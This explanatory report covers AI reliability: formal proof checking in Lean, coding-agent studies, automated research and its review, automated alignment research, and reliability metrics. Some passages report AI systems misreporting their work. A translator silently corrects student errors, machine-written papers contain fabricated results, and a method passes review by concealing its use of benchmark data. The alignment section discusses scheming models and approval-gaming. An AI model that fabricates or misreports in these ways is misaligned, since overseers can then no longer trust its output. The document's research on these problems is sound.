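| Misunderstanding how Lean represents something | 103 | A definition requires every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the infinitely many zeros above its degree, so no polynomial qualifies |
| Missing an unstated convention | 23 | The source means "for all sufficiently large N" but doesn't say so |
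| Repeating a misreported problem | 15 | A later paper omits the "at most" in an earlier one |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what an expression means |
| Copying a mathematical error in the source | 1 | Problem 728 |

In the first, second and fifth rows, which make up 87% of the corrections, the source was clear and the error arose in translation, so Problem 728 is unusual.

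These corrections don't show how many errors remain. The maintainers checked all 100 statements in a test set after releasing it and found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven were still valid problems and at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written, so any model would have failed them. Only three were weaker than intended, which could let a model earn credit for an easier problem. The set contained no open conjectures and included many simple test statements, so its error rate may not apply to open problems.

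Human reviewers read every new statement. Contributors also add simple facts that should follow from a new definition and prove them in Lean. For example, a definition of "density" should give the even numbers a density of one half. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in the collection. When the maintainers inspect the successful proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to recheck how the conjecture was stated.

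A proof of a misstated problem can still solve the intended one. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 had an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the proof also settled the intended problem.

It also helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof, because its author can't adjust it to fit a particular argument. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, OpenAI used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation.

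### Does the written proof match the formal one?

Even with the right statement, a Lean proof may not support the prose proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this fact and asked the model to write it in Lean. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one would have been misled.

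Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper estimates the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The numbers differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series. A later estimate involving pressure differs in both its bound and its method of proof.

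Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean code proves the theorem without using the paper's stronger estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on that estimate. But a mathematician who wanted to use the estimate elsewhere couldn't rely on the Lean code and would have to check the written proof.

These mismatches arise because a model usually revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't compare the code with the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can get its code accepted only by changing the argument.

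*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often this happens with a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%), so it was about 11 times as likely to be unfaithful when the student had made an error, which is when faithfulness matters most. In 12 cases, the system had silently fixed a small error, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. It was told to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong, but the faulty step wouldn't compile.

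Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't show how often ambiguity causes problems in ordinary papers. They used Astra to examine the two Navier–Stokes passages, and it described each mismatch in just over three minutes.

Translating a proof in smaller pieces can make its errors easier to find. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method that splits proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into segments instead of asking a program to find any proof of the theorem. If one segment has a gap, a faithful translation should fail at that point.

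### Comparing OpenAI's formal and written statements

OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for about 156 (42%) of the 372 problems in its October release. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were fairly confident about the result on the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is only nine lines and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake.

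Later that month, Xie (2026) published *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 of the 372 problems, chosen for their prominence. Xie used AI to read the papers and their Lean files, listed formal proofs of the main result for 19 of the 38 problems, and judged 17 of the formal statements faithful. Xie didn't compare the statement about the zeta function and covered only a special case of another result, the Mahler conjecture.

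The 17 statements make up about 11% of the problems with complete Lean proofs. The result is encouraging, but the most famous problems may have received the most care, and many of them are easy to state with standard definitions. Xie didn't run Lean on any of the files, and OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs still listed their review status as "unchecked".

At least one formal statement in the release differs from its paper. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, point to a manuscript about a simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The Lean version leaves out the manuscript's requirement that the complex be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes on what the formal proof covers, but a reader who saw only that the result had a Lean proof would not know about it.

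In *Paper2Lean* (2026), experts checked 494 formal items that AI had translated from 20 whole research papers and found that 473 were faithful. The other 21, about one per paper, did not match the papers, even though the code compiled.

### What a software test can miss

A Lean proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, but a software test covers only the inputs it runs. If a faulty program gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen tests will all pass about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). More tests will probably reveal that kind of fault, but they won't help if the person or model writing them has misunderstood the request, because a program that does the wrong thing can then pass them all.

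One task in Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* shows how this could happen. Astropy, a software library for astronomers, was silently converting one kind of data when users added it to a table. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead added a warning that the behaviour would change and left the conversion in place. It made this mistake in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 also misread the request in all five runs, but took only about seven steps.

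All ten repairs failed the project's own tests. If Claude had written a test from its reading of the request, that test would have checked for the warning and the repair would have passed. Mehta's study therefore shows the value of tests written by people who know what the software should do.

The agents would have seemed far more reliable without the project's tests. The table shows how often each agent submitted a repair in its 250 runs, and how often the repair passed the tests.

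| Model | Runs with a submitted repair | Runs that passed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |

Gemini submitted the fewest repairs but fixed more bugs than GPT-5. When an agent submits five repairs to a task and all are wrong, Mehta calls it a "silent semantic failure". This happened on 33 of the 50 tasks for Llama, 19 for GPT-5, 7 for Claude and 4 for Gemini. Nothing crashes in such a run, so a company that monitors only whether its agents finish would not notice the failures.

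Mehta tried two instructions that might have prevented these misreadings. When GPT-5 had to explain the bug and its plan before editing, its success rate rose only from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell slightly. When GPT-5 first had to write a test that failed because of the bug, its success rate was 44.0%. That instruction reduced its silent failures from 19 tasks to 16, but losses in two projects offset gains in the other three. A test written by the same agent can repeat the agent's misunderstanding, although Mehta attributes the losses to the extra work of writing tests for complicated software.

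In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The agent should have abstained and left the code unchanged. The four models had 50 runs each and edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of them, with GPT-5 doing so least often.

A change can pass the project's tests and still be unacceptable, since the tests may be incomplete, as Mehta acknowledges. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes by a broader standard, whether the project's maintainer would merge them. A maintainer might reject a change that passes every test because it solves the wrong problem, duplicates existing code or would be hard to maintain. This standard can catch empty answers that tests miss, but it depends on judgment, so the grades are less clear-cut than test results.

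### What people still have to read

Formal checking rules out invalid steps and can greatly reduce how much text people have to verify. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the nine-line formal statement and let Lean check the proof.

Most statements need more reading than that, because their meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the project. For example, the main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 items. Qiu and colleagues report that a tool that selects the relevant definitions left 14 for people to review. An error in any of the 14 could change the theorem's meaning, even if its wording looks right.

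*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes checking whether a formal statement matches the written one as the new bottleneck, now that models can produce working Lean code more easily. Models can help with this, but not yet reliably. Qiu and colleagues gave six models 197 pairs of written and formal statements, with the definitions needed to interpret them. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly and misjudged 34. Calling every pair a mismatch would have scored 56%. GPT-6 Astra supplied the first set of reference answers and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the score partly measures agreement between two models from the same company.

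A short statement can rarely capture everything a user wants from software. The Astropy tests could catch the unwanted warning because the project's developers had already decided how the table should behave. When nobody has made that decision, an agent has to guess what the user wants, and its own tests can only check that the code matches the guess.

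## What happens in research that no test can check?

Research often starts before anyone has decided what a good result would look like. A scientist choosing among ten hypotheses can't run them through Lean or a test suite. People have to judge such work by reading it, and their ratings of model-written ideas have poorly predicted how the ideas turn out.

Without a checker, extra attempts lose much of their value. A model that writes one good proof in fifty is useful if a program can find that proof, but when only one research idea in fifty is good, somebody has to judge fifty plausible proposals. Training suffers too, because a developer who can reward only approval may teach the model to win approval, as the experiments with human evaluators showed. Disputes also last longer. A counterexample can settle an argument about a lemma in minutes, but *Can we safely automate alignment research?*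 (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano on AI safety.

Carlsmith, a philosopher, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. In most of science, people have to interpret results, but further experiments can test their interpretations. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, people think and argue without ever seeing the answer.

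### Ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ratings of research ideas change once the ideas are carried out. The study used 19 ideas from human experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all about ways of prompting language models. Reviewers had already scored the written proposals. Each of 43 researchers then received one idea at random from topics they had chosen, spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Another 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing whose ideas they were.

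| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before → after | Model ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on every measure as finished projects. Their scores also fell significantly more. The final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the model's early advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

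Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once there were results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing power or barely beat a simple prompt.

In six of the model's proposals and none of the human ones, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals had earned high marks for excitement largely because of the replaced evaluation, in which native speakers of different languages would have rated the results. Such cases explain only a little of the drop, which remained when Si and colleagues left out all six.

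The drop can't be the usual disappointment that follows picking the top-rated proposals, because the ideas were assigned at random. Reviewers also judged both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. However, the model is old, and ideas about prompting may not be typical of research. In most cases, proposal ratings only weakly predicted the later scores, for human ideas as well as the model's.

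### Can automatic judges pick the best ideas?

If experts can't easily rank ideas, an automatic judge would at least need to match them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that 26 models had generated about the questions in their own papers. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

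Three models then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. On every measure, their ratings had a correlation of 0.35 or less with the scientists' ratings, even when the models could search the web. The models gave most ideas a score slightly above the middle of the scale. When Bao and colleagues tested a range of automatic methods on 5,000 pairs of ideas, the methods picked the idea that the scientist found more novel about as often as they would have by chance.

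A correlation of 0.35 wastes most of the benefit of generating many ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge's scores have a correlation r with quality. If the judge picks the top-scoring idea out of N, its quality will on average be

r × m(N)

standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 ideas, m is about 2.5, so a judge with r = 0.35 picks an idea about 0.88 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge would do almost as well with only three ideas to choose from (0.85).

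The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to adopt the model's ideas, though they rated them no lower in quality. Personal taste may therefore explain some of the disagreement with automatic judges. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the ratings, and in 69% of cases it correctly predicted which of two biology ideas a scientist would find more novel. They compare this with 61% agreement between human reviewers at conferences, but those reviewers were judging papers, so the figures measure different tasks. A model that predicts experts' taste could also repeat their mistakes, like those of the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues, who liked proposals that later disappointed.

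Newer judges do better in some tests. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared model judges with two experts on 50 research proposals. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the best three judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The judges still fall slightly short of the experts, because an average of two people's scores is less noisy than either person's scores. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agree with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average (0.56 divided by the square root of 0.78).

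How closely a model judge agrees with people also depends on what it assesses. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), which used 20 ideas, a model judge agreed with people less than they agreed with one another on quality, but more on one measure of novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared judgments of which research questions were less obvious. Two experts agreed in 60% of cases, but agreement between experts and models fell as low as 22%. The experts said that many questions from GPT-5.5 imitated the structure of a research gap without being as original. A model judge may reward that structure, since *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models also avoid calling any idea "not novel".

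### 166 papers without selection

Reviewers have more evidence for judging a finished paper than a proposal. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chose its own topics in AI research, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. The researchers kept the weak papers along with the strong ones. Volunteer reviewers, most of them experienced, wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers and could check each paper against its code, logs and raw results.

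The papers averaged 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 was the threshold for acceptance. No reviewer gave any paper more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Two of the 95 papers with at least two reviews reached that average.

Presentation received the highest marks (2.46 out of 4), followed by soundness (2.15) and contribution (2.00). Reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of reviews, often for covering too few data sets. Tang and colleagues conclude that the system reliably produced a clear, well-motivated claim but too little evidence to establish it. Some papers were still useful. Reviewers praised one for showing clearly that a simple correction did not explain the gains from an existing method.

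Other papers had worse problems than thin evidence. Reviewers described fabricated results in 21 reviews and invented methods or comparisons in 22. The study counts only the failures that somebody caught, so it can't support Tang and colleagues' claim that reviewers reliably caught the gravest ones. Reviewers filed 47 formal reports of integrity violations on 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had a report from only one reviewer, though some had no other reviewer. One paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4 although one of its three reviewers had raised concerns about its underlying files.

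An automatic reviewer gave the same system's papers an average score of 5.0 but rated fewer than 2% of them 6 or above. Most of its scores must therefore have been fairly close to the threshold, while people's ratings ranged from 0 to 6. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human experts re-reviewed ten AI-written papers that an automatic process had accepted and were markedly more critical.

Automatic reviewers can seem much more accurate on other papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score 50%. But a reviewer that has learned what good human papers look like may fail on model-written ones, where good prose is no longer a sign of good work. *Winning Reviews, Losing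 Discovery?* (2026) cites experiments in which fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance, and others in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its score.

### The worry about alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than their makers. Developers hope that models will do much of this research. In *Anti-slop interventions*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the models could produce convincing work that doesn't solve the problem.

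Demski describes a developer who tried a tool meant to build whole applications from a prompt. It seemed like magic on simple examples, but the excitement faded over the next few hours. Demski expects future models to impress people for months or years before the faults appear. A model might propose a safety method that the whole field accepts. Developers would then use the method on a far more powerful system, which might turn out to be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims.

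Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume the models doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful system is dangerous by releasing it, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful one. People judge such questions badly, and training models on their approval leaves the mistakes people are least likely to notice.

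Even sound studies can mislead when people combine them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is dangerous, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study would always find a safe system safe, and would find a dangerous one safe half the time. If the studies err independently, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would lead them to find any system safe. The chance of danger then falls only to about 9%, and another 90 studies with the same assumption would leave it at about 9%. Studies written by copies of one model seem especially likely to share assumptions.

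One commenter on Demski's post objects that "AI that produces slop" is just another name for weak AI. By this argument, if a model's safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for building more powerful AI should fail as well. Demski replies that developers can quickly test whether such an idea improves a system, and discard it if it doesn't. Long-term effects are harder to test. This fits the record of current models, which do far better where a program can check the result.

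The same commenter's stronger point is that a model that honestly answers "I don't know" hasn't solved the alignment problem either, and companies may build the dangerous system anyway. Demski accepts that the argument depends partly on developers being willing to stop when a model admits it doesn't know.

### How well do the replies hold up?

Carlsmith's main reply is that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Recent results support this where researchers have already agreed on a measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was

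(trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model's full ability − weak teacher)

so 0 means no improvement on the teacher and 1 means that the strong model reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The experiment used small models, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. The success was therefore limited, but the result also supports Carlsmith's reply, because a further test exposed the failure.

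*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study, has better evidence that its improvements carried over. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce known faults such as deception. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not refine it through experiments. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit based on long conversations. But according to the paper, a method can pass automatic review by concealing a step, such as the use of benchmark data. People also already knew how to measure these faults, so it remains open whether models can find the right thing to measure.

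Another reply is that judging work is often easier than producing it. The evidence supports this when a reviewer has something definite to check, such as a counterexample or the logs behind a table, but the execution study is evidence against it for ideas that haven't been tested. Finished reports can also be hard to compare. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), qualified participants agreed on which of two AI-written research reports was better only 58% of the time. A model judge agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, so it predicted their opinions well, but this doesn't show that those opinions were right.

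Models can help reviewers find faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's on nearly half of a set of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did, but were less often correct. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in a large conference trial preferred AI reviews for technical accuracy, but that the models had difficulty ranking problems by importance. That is a serious weakness when an answer's only fault is a missing decisive step.

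People also already manage unreliable human work. Reviewers of the model-written FARS papers disagreed about as much as reviewers at major AI conferences usually do. However, this reply is the weakest of the three for alignment. Carlsmith points out that people usually have evidence about how a colleague works, including whether the colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may lack such evidence about a model. Models may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being examined that it is in a test.

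Science also corrects its mistakes over time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. That mistake could last for decades without doing serious harm. But if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, the first clear evidence of their mistake may come after they have released it.

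Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the methods for judging research that can't be tested. Those methods need practice cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from research projects completed after the models' training cutoff, and comparing the agents' conclusions with what the researchers found.

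## How is reliability measured, and is it improving?

Whether language models have become more reliable depends on the measure. They complete much longer and harder tasks than they did a year ago, and they succeed more often, but there is much weaker evidence that they get consistent results on repeated attempts or can distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

### Four kinds of reliability

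Engineers in aviation and nuclear power judge a system by more than its average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues adapted this approach to AI agents, with twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task produce the same result. Robustness is whether an agent still succeeds when conditions change slightly. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how much harm its failures cause.

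To measure consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of successes, p. The task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score falls as the variation between attempts rises.

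In the audit tests described earlier, two attempts at the same task had different outcomes 19% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Outcome consistency was therefore about 0.62 for Claude and 0.78 for Gemini. Gemini scored higher even though it passed far fewer attempts, because it failed every attempt at more than half of the tasks.

Running a task only a few times makes agents look more consistent than they are. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent with a true 50% chance of success would average 0.2 for consistency instead of 0.

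Other consistency measures compare an agent's actions, their order, and the cost of each run. Variation in these isn't always a fault. An auditor may need an agent to follow the same procedure every time, but a mathematician would be glad to have two different proofs.

Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when some of its tools fail, its robustness to faults is 0.75. To measure this, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed date formats and the names of data fields, and reworded each instruction in five ways.

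To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. They leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster, but this example shows that the safety score can hide one too.

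### Scoring stated confidence

Calibration error measures how far an agent's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. The tester sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence. If a group contains n answers with an average confidence of c, and a share y of them is right, then

calibration error = sum over groups of (n/N) × |y − c|

The AUROC, introduced earlier, measures discrimination: the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (c − y)² over single answers, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.)

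The table compares three invented agents that each get six of ten answers right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose between answers. The third is badly overconfident, yet a user who rejected every answer given with less than 90% confidence would keep all six right answers and none of the wrong ones. The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to summarise predictability, ranks the third agent last.

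The third agent would be the most useful to someone who has 50 machine-written proofs and time to read five. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs calibration more, because an agent that assigns 85% confidence to a wrong answer could do real damage.

### What a test of research ability needs

None of these measures helps if the record of attempts is incomplete. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises four shortcomings in the evidence about AI and research mathematics, which Terence Tao identified in a 2026 lecture. People announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what the computing cost. It is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the work, and how much of a solution was already in the literature the model learned from. The paper adds that people rarely compare different models on the same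 problems.

Their benchmark tries to avoid all five. Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked only conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone and without internet access. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The checking software accepts a proof only if the statement it proves is identical to the testers' copy, so a model can't pass by proving an easier version.

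A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) settled none.

Astra's score depends on the budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the testers' software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Astra therefore had a larger budget than intended, and it disproved a third conjecture, from 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score.

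They also ran the same model again with larger budgets and other changes to the setup. These further attempts provide rare evidence of how much luck matters on open problems.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74, on infinite graphs | 6 of 6 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | 1 of 3 |
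| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

With even a 5% chance of success per attempt on those 56 conjectures, Astra would have succeeded in about nine of its 172 attempts. So trying again a few times wouldn't have helped on most of the benchmark, though it did help on the three conjectures with mixed results. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

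The six solutions to conjecture 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments. Astra's outcome on that problem was perfectly consistent, although its route wasn't.

Requiring Lean proofs has drawbacks. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean, so the score may underestimate its mathematical ability. Partial results earn no credit. The checker also rejects every empty answer, so the score doesn't show how often the model would have given one to a person who asked for an ordinary proof.

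Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, lists solutions to 17 of the 68 conjectures as of 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. The list includes anyone's solution, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so the total can't be read as a score of 25%. Once a solution is public, newer models may learn it in training, and testers will have to drop that conjecture when they compare those models with older ones.

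### How little ten problems settle

Suppose a model solves a share s of n problems, and the problems are a random sample of the kind we care about. A standard 95% range for its true success rate, called the Wilson interval, is

[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For seven successes out of ten, the range runs from 40% to 89%. For five out of ten it is 24% to 76%, and for nine out of ten it is 60% to 98%. These are the scores that OpenAI's model alone achieved in First Proof's June and October tests, and that ProofCouncil achieved in October, so luck in the choice of problems could account for much of the difference.

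If a model solves 70 out of 100 problems, the range for its true success rate narrows to between 60% and 78%. A tester would need about 320 problems to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

Even 68 problems are too few to measure a low success rate precisely. Astra's two successes are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 10%, and a model with no successes could have a true rate of up to 5%. The official scores therefore don't establish that Astra is better than the other four models. Astra's repeated attempts at conjectures 74 and 126 are strong evidence that it can settle them, but the other models had only one attempt at each.

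A tester with a limited budget has to choose between more problems and more attempts. With n problems and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p)/k) / n

Suppose the true average is 70%, and the variance comes equally from differences between problems and differences between attempts at the same problem. One attempt at each of ten problems gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Five attempts at each problem reduce it only to 11 points, whereas using the same 50 runs on 50 different problems reduces it to 6.5. Repeated attempts are still needed to tell whether success on a particular problem was luck.

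### A protocol for a small test

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence collected under those conditions. If the model, the prompt or a tool changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. A researcher could meet these requirements in their own field with a fairly simple test.

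1. Choose the problems before running the model, and write down the decisive step of each one. Unpublished problems from the researcher's own work are best, because the model can't have learned their solutions.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, harness and spending limit. Run each problem at least five times without help, and keep every output.
3. Remove anything that identifies the source and mix in some answers written by people. Graders should record separately whether a step is false and whether the answer takes the decisive step. The first question identifies wrong answers and the second identifies empty ones. If two people grade the same answers, their disagreements show how firm the grades are.
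4. Count abstentions separately, and score them above wrong and empty answers.
5. Add the cost of the model to the cost of the graders' time, and divide by the number of useful answers.

Pan and colleagues count an abstention as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete. That is reasonable for a system that can pass the question to a person, but a model that always abstained would then have a perfect record. Giving abstentions zero points and deducting points for bad answers, as in the guessing rule, avoids this problem.

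Suppose two models each make five attempts at each of 20 problems. An attempt costs $4, and paying a specialist to check an answer costs $600. Abstentions need no checking.

| | Useful | Wrong | Empty | Abstained | Score, if each bad answer loses a point | Cost per useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 25 | 45 | 0 | −40 | $2,013 |
| Model Y | 25 | 8 | 7 | 60 | +10 | $976 |

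Model X gives more useful answers, but each useful answer costs twice as much because specialists have to read 70 bad ones. If a program could check the answers for free, X would be cheaper, at about $13 per useful answer against $16 for the other model. Which model is better therefore depends on whether specialists or a program check the answers.

### Has consistency improved?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months to mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose substantially over the period. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones.

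Some measures of reliability improved more than others. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Models got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the customer service tasks but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

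That last result matters most to a reader trying to pick out the good answers, since better calibration alone doesn't help with that.

The weak trend in consistency is harder to interpret because the measure, by design, does not take into account whether an agent succeeds or fails. An agent could, for example, have the same chance of success on every task.

| Chance of success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Outcome consistency |
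|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.64 |

If the agent's success rate rises from 10% to 90%, its outcome consistency first falls to zero and then returns to where it started, though users would consider the agent far more reliable. A model can therefore improve greatly on pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts, without improving on outcome consistency.

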